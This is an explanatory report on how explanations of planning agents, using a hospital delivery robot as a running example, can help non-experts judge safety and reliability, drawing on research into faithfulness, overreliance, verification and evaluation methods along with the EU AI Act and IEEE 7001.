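# Explaining planning agents to non-experts so that they can check safety and reliability

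## What is a planning agent, and what does a non-expert need to check?

A planning agent is a computer system that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Delivery robots, underwater inspection vehicles and software assistants that run errands on the web are all planning agents. Many people who depend on them are non-experts, with no training in planning, machine learning or formal logic. Explainable planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to explain to people what such an agent will do and why. For safety, an explanation is useful only if it helps the reader tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, and a reliable agent from one that often fails.

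### Planners, plans and policies

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. It searches using a planning model, a description of the world that covers the facts the planner tracks, what must be true before each action, what the action changes, and how much time, money or other resources it uses. A plan is one sequence of actions for one starting situation, while a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet.

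The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) puts these definitions into symbols. Let S be the set of possible situations, or states, and A the set of actions. The model is a function that takes an action and a state and returns the next state and a cost. A plan is a list of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that turns the initial state into a goal state, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, c₁ + … + cₙ. A policy is a function from S to A. A person can read a short plan from top to bottom, but a policy has an entry for every state. The number of states doubles with each yes-or-no fact in the model, so twenty such facts allow about a million states.

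Take an invented case. A hospital robot must bring medicine from the pharmacy to Ward B within 10 minutes. The main corridor takes 4 minutes and the service passage takes 7. According to the planning model, the corridor is closed for cleaning. Engineers often write such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation from 1998, and in a simplified form of it the trip through the passage looks like this:

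```
action: take-service-passage
  precondition: (at robot pharmacy) and (open service-passage)
  effect:       (at robot ward-b) and not (at robot pharmacy)
  cost:         7 minutes
```

The precondition is what must be true before the robot can set off, and the effect is what has changed afterwards. Taking the corridor is a separate action that takes 4 minutes and has the precondition that the corridor is open. The model lists the corridor as closed, so the planner cannot use that action. It returns a slower plan that still meets the deadline, in which the robot loads the medicine, takes the service passage and hands the medicine over.

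During those 7 minutes, the robot has to wait for a lift, and it waits in front of a fire door. The model has no fact for "blocks a fire door", so the planner cannot prefer a plan that keeps the door clear.

### Classical planners, learned policies and language-model agents

The robot in the example runs on a classical planner, which searches a model written by a person. It could instead run on a learned policy, which is trained by trial and reward or by imitating demonstrations. It could also be a language-model agent, which is a language model that plans and acts through tools such as a browser, a code runner or, in this case, the robot's controls.

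*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches for robots. Classical planners can be audited when an accurate model exists, but engineers have to build that model carefully, and the search can take a great deal of computation as objects and steps multiply. Learned policies respond quickly, but their performance depends on the training data, and any formal guarantee has to come from a separate checking program. Language models accept instructions in ordinary words, which is a large practical advantage, yet Xu and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes reached a valid plan partway through their reasoning and then replaced it with a faulty one.

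These differences matter to a non-expert mainly because they determine what there is to explain. A classical planner comes with a written model that someone can translate into plain language. A learned policy may consist only of the numbers in a neural network. A language-model agent produces fluent text about its plan, but that text may not match what determined its actions.

### Three separate checks

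The robot's plan is acceptable if it works in the model, the model matches the world, and the goal and rules are what people want. A plan can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

A computer can check a plan against the model. Xu and colleagues use a standard plan validator that steps through the plan and returns one of three verdicts. VALID means that every step is possible, the plan breaks no explicit safety rule and it reaches the goal. SAFE-BUT-NOT-GOAL means that the steps are permissible but the plan doesn't reach the goal, as when the robot loads the medicine and stays in the pharmacy. UNSAFE means that the plan breaks a safety rule or includes a step whose precondition does not hold. In their standard tests, most UNSAFE verdicts result from unmet preconditions. These labels can badly mislead a lay reader. The validator would label a plan to use the closed corridor UNSAFE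 even if the floor were dry and empty, and it would label the plan that blocks the fire door VALID.

Xu and colleagues state that a verdict of VALID holds only relative to the task description given to the validator. It does not cover omissions from the model, or failures of perception and physical execution, so someone has to compare the model with the building. If the cleaners finished an hour ago, for example, the model contains a wrong fact and the robot is taking a needless detour. Monitoring can catch some errors of this kind. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes an underwater vehicle that detected in mid-mission that two points on its route were not connected. Its software had a list of the facts on which the rest of the plan relied, including this connection, so it could raise the alarm and identify the later step that would fail. The fire door is a harder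 case because the fact is missing from the model, and this kind of monitor checks only facts that the model contains.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of systems that predict the consequences of actions, argues that accurate prediction alone does not show that a system is safe, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, evaluation or execution. The hospital's model could predict the arrival time to the second and still give no useful information about fire doors.

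If an engineer adds the missing fact, the robot's plan remains valid until somebody also adds a rule against blocking the door. Nobody can write that rule in the model's language until the fact is there. Choosing the rules depends on what people want, which usually differs from what they manage to write down. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) count this difference among the central difficulties of AI safety. Their proposed remedy has three components that closely parallel the checks here: a verifier, a world model and a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of acceptable effects. They require the world model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification. This is demanding, because the hospital robot's engineers would have to think of the fire door in advance.

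This division of labour suggests that non-experts can contribute most by checking a plan against what they know about the place where it will be carried out. A nurse knows that the cleaners have left, that there is a fire door beside the lift, and that nobody on the ward would want an escape route blocked so that a delivery arrives on time. The nurse doesn't need to check preconditions, because a validator is likely to do that better. An explanation that only shows that the plan works in the model doesn't draw on the nurse's knowledge of the ward.

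### Safety, reliability and the range of situations

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, for instance that the robot never blocks a fire door. Reliability is how dependably the agent completes its task within the stated limits, which here means how often the medicine arrives within 10 minutes. A robot can meet one standard and fail the other. If it never leaves its charging dock, it blocks no fire doors but also delivers no medicine. If it takes the service passage on every trip, it may deliver on time for years while blocking the fire door every day.

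The word "safety" sometimes has a broader meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues use it for the most important specifications of correct behaviour in general, which they note departs from the strict sense in formal methods. What counts as a safety property can also depend on the case. If a patient needs an antidote, a late delivery is the bad thing that must never happen, so the deadline becomes part of a safety property.

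One blocked door disproves the claim that the robot never blocks doors. Checking reliability takes a longer record, and even a good record leaves more doubt than people tend to expect. A robot that is late on 3 trips in 100 on average still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 100 trips in a row on time. Records also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose test mileage stops being a good guide once other drivers get used to them and drive more aggressively around them. A new cleaning rota could likewise make the hospital robot's record a poor guide.

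The check also depends on whether the person is judging a plan or a policy. A nurse can approve today's plan by following three steps from one starting point, but approving the robot's policy requires good reason to trust the robot in every situation it may meet, including a full lift, a bed parked in the passage and an evacuation. Good behaviour today is weak evidence of how the robot would behave in those situations. Nobody can read through a policy with a million entries either, so researchers have developed policy summaries, which are short selections of examples, rules or text meant to convey how a policy behaves in general.

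### Who the non-experts are

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the end user of a planning system from two kinds of developer: the domain designer, who builds the planning model, and the algorithm designer, who works on the search algorithm. The algorithm designer may want to see the search step by step to debug it. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that end users are better served by explanations that refer to the model and not the algorithm.

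"End user" is still too narrow for safety, because an agent can harm people who never use it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering body IEEE. The draft separates users and the wider public, including bystanders, from three expert groups: safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. In the hospital, the nurse who sends for the medicine is a user. The patient waiting for it depends on the robot but doesn't give it orders. A visitor on the far side of the fire door is a bystander and may not know that the robot exists.

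Non-experts differ from developers in what they can look at and what they can do about it. A developer can open the code, rerun the plan and repair the fault. A nurse has perhaps a minute to let the robot continue, stop it or call someone. Winfield and colleagues suggest that the user of a care robot should be able to ask why it did something and, at a higher level, what it would do "if I fell down". The second question is about the policy and is more informative for safety. The draft asks for much less for bystanders. The system should identify itself as a machine and, at higher levels, give warnings and information about the data it records. That would do little for the visitor behind the door, who has to rely on somebody else having checked.

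Winfield and colleagues also borrow from safety certification the distinction between verification, which means checking that a system is correct, and validation, which means checking that it is the right system for the job. Certifiers have technical specifications and test evidence for both, but a non-expert has only the explanation and some knowledge of where the agent works.

### Why a sequence of decisions is hard to explain

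Much of the early work on explainable AI dealt with single predictions, such as whether a picture shows a cat. A common technique is feature attribution, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), explains why this technique is not enough for agents. Applied to a learned policy, it may reveal which features led to an action, but not how the action serves the agent's longer-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. For example, highlighting a "corridor closed" sign would show the nurse why the robot turned left, but not where it will be four minutes later.

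A step may also serve a purpose much later in the plan. Fox and colleagues mention a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this to keep the supply within thermal limits at the evening peak, when the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure. Someone who looked only at the afternoon step would have had trouble seeing why it was there.

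Baier and colleagues list more things to explain: the sequence of decisions and what led to it, the algorithm that produced it, and the environment in which the agent acts, including any differences between the agent's model and reality. The objective can also be hard to explain, since it may be a goal, a numerical reward or a requirement on the whole course of events. Even a plain list of actions is unreadable when it has hundreds or thousands of steps.

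After the agent has decided what to do, things can also happen during execution that its model did not capture. Baier and colleagues name unmodelled side effects of the agent's own actions as one source, but leave open how a system should account for such events. The blocked fire door is one of these side effects. An explanation drawn from the model alone, even one that is otherwise clear and accurate, will omit it.

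### From expert systems to explainable planning

People wanted programs to explain themselves before the current field existed. In the 1970s, researchers built MYCIN, an expert system that used several hundred hand-written rules to advise doctors on infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it answered questions in ways meant for both specialists and non-experts. When MYCIN asked whether an infection was hospital-acquired, the user could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer and the conditions already established. Typing HOW showed the basis for any of those conditions, which was sometimes just the user's own earlier answer.

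The limits became clear when researchers tried to teach medical students with the same rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) discusses the rule that a patient under 8 should not receive tetracycline. MYCIN could display the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A student could see that the program had followed its rule but could not judge whether the rule was sound. A nurse who reads "corridor closed, so passage" is in much the same position.

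Interest revived in the 2010s with an explainable AI research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, which at first emphasised classifiers. In 2017, Fox and colleagues responded by calling for explainable planning. They argued that planners are well placed to be explained because their models describe what can be done in a domain without describing how the search works, and people can understand such models. They set out six questions that a planner should be able to answer: why it did something, why it did not do something else, why its proposal is safer, cheaper or more efficient than the user's, why something cannot be done, why it needs to replan, and why it does not. Several of these require a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this and not that?"

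That list includes safety only as a way of ranking two plans, and the safer of two plans can still block a fire door. Fox and colleagues also treat a request for explanation as an attempt to get information that the system has and the questioner lacks. In the hospital, however, the nurse has the important information, because the planner has no data about the door.

A workshop on explainable planning soon followed at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, and by 2020 there was enough work for Chakraborti and colleagues to survey. The work has since spread to learned policies and robots, although Baier and colleagues complain that the communities borrow too little from one another. The workshop is now called Human-Aware and Explainable Planning, and its aims have shifted slightly. Fox and colleagues had presented explanation as a step towards building trust. The workshop's page,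 ICAPS's *HAXP* (2025), gives the aim as "building and calibrating trust", which allows for good explanations that reduce the user's trust in the agent.

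## When does an explanation contain enough to judge safety?

### Reasons for an action and evidence that it is safe

A hospital robot on its way to Ward B could display the message "Main corridor closed. Taking service passage. Arrival in 7 minutes." This is a good, short explanation of why the robot turned left, which is what most people in the corridor would ask, but it doesn't mention fire doors.

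Evidence can also come without any explanation. A camera beside the lift would show within a day that the robot waits in front of the fire door, but would reveal nothing about the planner. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that most explainable AI methods explain a system's individual outputs but leave out the quality checks that determine whether anyone should trust the system.

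Suppose the robot instead displayed "Stops on this trip: ground-floor lift, up to 2 minutes; Ward B desk", with a photograph of each place. This message gives no reason for choosing the passage, but a nurse who looks at the first photograph will see the fire door behind the robot. The list of stops is therefore the better explanation for judging safety.

### Six conditions

An explanation contains enough for a person to judge a safety claim if it meets six conditions:

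1. It is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what the agent did or what determined its choice.
2. It covers every situation that the safety claim is about.
3. The model behind it matches the world on the points that matter to the claim.
4. It uses concepts that the person has.
5. Checking it costs the person less than redoing the task.
6. It would look different if the agent were unsafe.

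Researchers mostly study these requirements separately. The case for each is easiest to see from what goes wrong without it.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, for a single isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps a person check the answer. They are right about the planner's reasons. A separate program could list the robot's stops without any information about how the planner chose the route, and the nurse could still use the list as long as the stops were correct. The reasons matter when the nurse wants to predict other trips. A nurse who is told that the robot avoided the corridor because of the cleaning would expect that it will probably use the corridor tomorrow. That prediction is wrong if the real reason was a weak wireless signal.

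How much an explanation must cover depends on the claim being checked. A list of today's stops is enough to judge today's trip. But to judge whether the robot never blocks a fire door, the hospital would need a list of every place it may stop, including where it halts when a bed is in the way or its battery runs down.

The list is also only as accurate as the map and photographs used to make it. If builders moved a fire door last month, an older photograph will show plain wall where the door is now. But not every mismatch matters for this check. The outdated entry about cleaning in the corridor delays the robot by three minutes but doesn't affect whether a given stop blocks a door.

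A nurse who has never seen the waypoint map can't use the instruction "hold at waypoint 14", although it is faithful and precise and an engineer might prefer it. "Outside the lift, beside the linen room" describes the same spot in terms the nurse would understand. The reader also needs to know what a bad outcome looks like. Fok and Weld point out that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a correct one.

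The time it takes to check an explanation affects whether anyone will check it. A second-by-second log of the robot's position contains every stop, but a nurse could need many minutes to find the one that matters, while looking at two photographs takes a few seconds.

The last condition is easy to overlook because a message can be true, clear and quick to read and still fail it. A robot that waited well clear of the fire door would display the same words about the closed corridor, although the photographs would differ. Reading the words therefore gives the nurse no reason to think the robot is more or less safe.

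### Completeness against comprehensibility

An explanation that covers every situation is hard to keep readable. Paterakis and colleagues define completeness as how accurately a description captures a model's behaviour, and interpretability as the ability to present that behaviour in terms that people easily understand. A printout of the robot's whole policy would be complete but unreadable. A short summary such as "The robot drives carefully" is easy to understand, but it gives people almost no information about what the robot does.

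*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure this trade-off. A policy graph is a simplified map of an agent's behaviour that researchers build by observing the agent. They describe each situation with a few plain facts, such as "carrying medicine" or "lift full", and record how often the agent takes each action there and what happens next. A user then proposes a "desire", which is a set of situations and the action to expect in them, such as handing over the medicine at the ward desk. The word is a label for a pattern of behaviour and doesn't imply that the robot has feelings.

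For each situation s, the graph yields a probability I(s) that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire. When I(s) reaches a chosen threshold C, the graph attributes an "intention" to the agent. If P(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in situation s, the two measures are:

```
interpretability = sum of P(s)           over all s with I(s) ≥ C
reliability      = sum of P(s) × I(s)    over the same s,
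                   divided by interpretability
```

Interpretability is the share of the time for which the graph offers an explanation, and reliability is how often that explanation is right. Reliability in this sense does not measure how dependably the robot does its job.

Suppose the robot spends 50% of its time in situations from which it will hand over the medicine with probability 0.96, 30% in situations where the probability is 0.7, and 20% where it is 0.3. The choice of threshold then has the following effect:

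| Threshold C | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 75% |

A lax threshold produces explanations for all of the robot's behaviour, but they are wrong a quarter of the time. Tightening the threshold produces explanations that nearly always hold but leaves half of the behaviour unexplained.

Both measures are averages, so they can hide rare cases that matter for safety. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied them to 830 short recorded drives from a data set for self-driving cars. With a threshold of 0.5, the graph could attribute an intention 75.7% of the time, and the car fulfilled it with 92.0% certainty. But the graph attributed an intention to let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk only 1.0% of the time, and in 16.4% of those cases the car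 did not slow down or stop. Montese and colleagues suggest harmless reasons, such as steering around people who were not in the car's lane, but their description of each situation was too coarse to show which reason applied. These cases make up less than 0.2% of the driving and barely affect the overall scores, but a safety reviewer would want to look at them first. The map in the data also lacked a stretch of lane divider, so the explanation placed one lane change later than it happened.

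Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use an invented traffic light to show that an average can even give the worse description a better score. The light is green 5% of the time, and the agent should go ahead only then. One graph keeps green separate from the other colours, while another groups green with yellow. On a common measure of uncertainty about the agent's next action, where lower is better, the first graph scores 0.89 and the second 0.71. The second scores better even though it no longer separates the colour that means go from one that doesn't. A description of the hospital robot that grouped evacuations with busy afternoons could score well in the same way.

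The trade-off is easier to manage if the explanation has to be complete only about the safety claim. For example, a list of every place where a robot may stop can be complete enough to check whether it will block a fire door, even though the list omits the robot's speed, routes and reasons. If software limits the robot to twelve stopping places, twelve photographs could cover them all, even for a policy with a million entries. The photographs alone could not establish that the software enforces this limit.

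### Explanations that make an answer easier to verify

Fok and Weld's main argument is about decisions where an AI recommends an option, perhaps with an explanation, and a person decides. Researchers had hoped that explanations would help the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Usually this didn't happen, and in many studies explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Fok and Weld conclude that explanations help only to the extent that they let the person verify the recommendation.

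In their model case, an AI answers that a maze has a way through and highlights a path. Finding a path can take a long search, but following the highlighted one takes seconds. NP-complete problems have the same asymmetry, since they are hard to solve but their solutions are quick to check. The person does not have to trust the AI, and needs to solve only the mazes where the highlighted path fails.

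A valid path shows that the maze has a way out, but if the path runs through a wall, there may still be another way out. A single path also isn't enough to tell which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, the nurse can't check the claim "fastest available route" without seeing the alternatives.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from earlier experiments. By their count, the explanation made it possible to verify the AI's answer in five tasks, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the remaining three people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Most of the unhelpful explanations were feature attributions. Highlighted phrases may show why a program rated a film review as positive, but a reader still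 has to read the review to know whether the rating is right. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the studies were finished, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

They also limit the argument to single decisions and expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and audits. The argument applies directly to a nurse who approves one trip, but less directly to a hospital that has to approve the robot's whole policy, which is closer to an audit.

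### The costs and benefits of checking

People often accept wrong answers from AI systems. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this overreliance is a strategic choice, whereas some other researchers have blamed fixed habits of mind. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a correct answer, and often find that checking isn't worth it. If studying the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, the explanation will not change their behaviour.

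In a simple version of this account, a person checks when p × L > c, where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and c is the time or effort needed for a check that would catch the error. If a nurse expects one bad plan in 100, and a bad plan loses the nurse an hour, a check is worth at most 36 seconds. As the robot gets better, p falls and the nurse has less reason to check, so the remaining failures are more likely to go unnoticed. The nurse may also count only losses on the ward, even though a blocked fire door most endangers the visitor behind it.

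Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first study, with 340 participants, highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares and were tedious to solve unaided. The researchers had expected an effect in the medium mazes too.

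In the second study, some participants got the same path in the form of written directions ("left, up, right"). These were no better than no explanation, presumably because they were laborious to follow on the maze. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue wherever it continued after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

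These results are good evidence that people check more when checking takes less effort. They are weaker evidence about safety, because whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path visibly went through a wall, so the explanation was guaranteed to look different in the unsafe case. The message about the closed corridor could read the same whether or not the plan is safe, and making it easier to read would not help the nurse find the fire door.

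### Later tests

Later experiments have mostly used answers from language models rather than plans, but they test the same idea. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions together with a language model's answers, and varied whether each answer came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, although only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) uses this experiment to distinguish features that make an answer easier to check from features that only make it look more authoritative.

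Two studies fit that distinction. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who had a language model's explanation relied on the AI more than people who had only the source document, and this greater reliance was associated with poorer detection of the AI's errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase overreliance. Participants could also see evidence, and they often used it to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations.

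More accurate models can give explanations that are harder to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's justifications help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to do worst on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers came with convincing justifications. The raters in this comparison were other language models, whose verdicts agreed moderately well with those of students. In a separate test, 19 students correctly judged 83.6% of answers to competition mathematics problems without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgements in 152, so the justifications probably had little effect.

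Presentation can still affect how many errors people catch. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Those who read ordinary text detected 73.5% of errors, while those who saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram detected 85.6% and were slightly faster. Nine in ten solutions in the study's pool contained an error, so the result is little evidence of how often people would reject good solutions. Zhu and colleagues found that rewording a justification without adding information did not help their raters. The two findings are compatible if a clear layout helps mainly by saving people effort, since a language-model rater may not need that help.

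### Who should do the verifying?

One view is that laypeople can verify an agent's plans if the explanations are good enough. Chakraborti and colleagues say the purpose of explaining a plan is to let a person verify that it has a certain property, such as being optimal. The property could also be that the plan blocks no fire door. The maze studies show that people without special training can catch nearly every error when the check is quick and the error is visible. The hospital nurse also knows things about the ward that no expert at the manufacturer knows. The view is much less plausible for policies, because no one can read through all the situations they cover.

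The opposing view is that experts and formal tools should do the verifying, while laypeople learn when to use the agent and when not to. A program can check far more situations than a person, who may get bored. Some of its results are also unsuitable for laypeople. For example, Chakraborti and colleagues mention certificates which prove that a planning task has no solution. These can be very complicated and are meant for designers and software assistants, not end users. Fok and Weld give an example of what laypeople could learn instead. A camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it there without checking its calculations. A nurse could similarly learn not to send the robot out during a fire drill. The weakness of this view is that formal tools check the agent against a model, so they would miss problems involving the hospital's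 fire doors, which its model leaves out.

A third group of arguments is for questioning and testing the agent rather than reading its reasons, which can be persuasive but wrong. A nurse can park a trolley in the passage and see what the robot does. The method of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues makes this kind of testing more systematic. Anyone can propose what an agent is trying to do and check the proposal against its recorded behaviour. For example, someone might propose that every agent in a cooking game aims to serve soup, but the records show that an agent in one kitchen layout never served any. Non-experts can also find good hypotheses, but they need more attempts than experts. However, people can learn only about the behaviour they think to test.

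The nurse and an engineer can divide the work of checking the six conditions. The nurse is well placed to judge whether an explanation matches the ward, is understandable and is worth the time. Nobody can tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful or covers every situation, so an engineer or a formal tool has to check these points. For the robot, an engineer would guarantee that the list of stopping places is complete, and the nurse would look at the photographs. Questions such as "Where does it go when the fire alarm sounds?" would help them find situations they had both forgotten.

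### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the system to use, here the hospital rather than the individual nurse. The system must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", though the trade-off described above makes it hard to meet all four requirements at once. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks and the arrangements for human oversight. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable".

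Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. This requirement is closest to the view that laypeople should learn to use a system properly. A nurse could have all these abilities in the ordinary sense and still be unable to learn about the fire door from the robot's screen.

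Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. A 2026 amendment delayed the date for stand-alone systems in the categories listed in Annex III of the Act by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties, including human oversight, stayed the same. The date for high-risk systems built into regulated products is August 2028, according to Song Tae-seop (2026) in the Korean outlet Wikitree. A delivery robot is more likely to belong to this second group, if it counts as high-risk at all.

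IEEE 7001, the transparency standard whose draft Winfield and colleagues described, is voluntary and more specific. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each group of people, and whoever specifies or assesses a system decides which level it should reach. For users, level 1 means written information with example scenarios, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, a user can ask the care robot why it did something, and at level 4, what it would do if the user fell. Level 5 is a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs. The message about the closed corridor would be a reasonable answer at level 3. A nurse would need level 4 to ask where the robot will wait if the lift is full, and would still have to think of the question.

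## How can an explanation be tested?

Researchers test explanations in very different ways, partly because they disagree about what it means to understand an agent. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) argues that every test implies a definition of understanding. A satisfaction survey, for example, implies that people understand an agent if enough of them feel they do. A nurse who approves a robot's plans needs to understand the robot well enough to tell safe plans from unsafe ones. Most of the common tests measure this ability only indirectly.

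### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

The easiest test is to show people an explanation and ask what they think of it. Merhout and Inclezan (2026) did this in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* with a program that schedules nurses' shifts. A user can ask why a nurse, Howard, did not get the day shift on 8 February. The program then forces that shift into the schedule, searches again and reports which rules or preferences the new schedule breaks. Giving Howard the shift would mean that his colleague Yanni had to work a night shift, although she prefers days.

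Merhout and Inclezan showed this explanation and one other to 12 people and asked, "Does this explanation make sense?" For Howard's explanation, nine said yes, three said yes after rereading it, and nobody said no. Yet the software had not established the explanation's claim that "all possible schedules" with Howard on the day shift would violate the program's policies. The search was taking too long, so the software stopped it after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found. A note said that other schedules might violate different policies, but it did not mention that the search was unfinished. Five of the 12 wanted more information, but none of them could have known about the unfinished search.

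The survey is reasonable evidence that people can read the sentences. It had no comparison group and no deliberately wrong explanation, so it can't show whether people would notice a mistake. It also had only 12 respondents. Even if one reader in five would answer no, there is a 7% chance that none of the 12 would.

An explanation can also please people without teaching them anything. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age to claim a US state pension in invented cases. After each practice case, everyone saw the right answer. One group of 63 saw nothing else. Another group also got an empty, or "placebic", explanation, for instance that claiming at 70 would pay this person the most in the long run. The third group got a useful explanation, for instance that this person would live a long time and so should claim later to get higher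 monthly payments.

In a later test without help, people's choices were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 years after empty ones and 2.87 years after none. Useful explanations were clearly better than empty ones, but their advantage over no explanation was clear only in the bonuses people earned for accuracy. People given empty explanations were still just as satisfied with the program as those given useful ones. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that useful explanations improved people's scores on chess puzzles but made no clear difference to their survey ratings.

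In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) review ways to test explanations of agents that learn by trial and reward. They argue that people's ratings of explanations measure opinions, which can depend on who answers and how the researcher words the question. They would still collect ratings alongside other measures, because people may not use an explanation they dislike. Ratings can also reveal when people are confident but wrong.

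### Faithfulness computed without people

Another approach tests an explanation without human participants. A researcher writes a simple account of the agent, such as a short list of rules, and a computer counts how often the rules match what the agent does. If the rules match the hospital robot's choice in 970 of 1,000 recorded situations, they are 97% faithful on this measure. According to Rachum and colleagues, this approach assumes that understanding a complex model means having a simpler one that produces similar results.

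This kind of test is quick and repeatable, and it can expose false explanations that a reader could not spot. It is also much easier than recruiting participants. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining agents that learn by trial and reward, only 16 of which included a user study.

However, there is no single measure of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks such measures down into three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one and how to combine the results. Existing measures differ in these choices and can rank the faithfulness of two explanations differently. Like the scores for policy graphs, a measure that averages over all situations can hide rare cases that matter for safety.

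Even a perfect score would not show that anyone understands the explanation, since a complete account of a policy can be unreadable.

### Predicting the agent's next action or goal

In a prediction test, people see an explanation and then say what the agent will do or what it is trying to achieve. Understanding here means being able to predict the agent. Gyevnar and Towers describe several versions, which would look like this for the hospital robot:

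| What people predict | Example question | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will the robot turn left or wait? | People may guess correctly; one action reveals little about a long plan; the test is awkward when there are many possible actions |
| Overall goal | Is it trying to save time or battery power? | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Is it heading for the lift or the charging dock? | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
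| What would change its action | What would make it take the corridor instead? | Finding the smallest sufficient change can take a lot of computation |

They also suggest recording how long people take to answer, which is easy but gives very noisy data. When people and agents work together, researchers can measure how well the team does its task, or how often its members get in each other's way. But a team may do well without any explanation, and conflicts between its members are hard to measure.

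A prediction test also limits what the explanation may contain. If the question is what the robot will do next, the explanation can't include the next action. A nurse might find that information useful, but it would give away the answer.

Towers and colleagues used goal prediction to test explanations with 100 people and the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They trained agents to pursue four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Participants were right 53.0% of the time with a short video of the agent in a similar situation, 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards, 28.7% with a written description of its next action, and 22.5% with a picture highlighting what had influenced that action.

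People's ratings hardly reflected these differences. On a five-point scale of how well the explanation helped them understand the agent's goal, they gave the video 3.56 and the next-action description 3.50. When people were "very confident" in an answer based on that description, they were right only 21% of the time.

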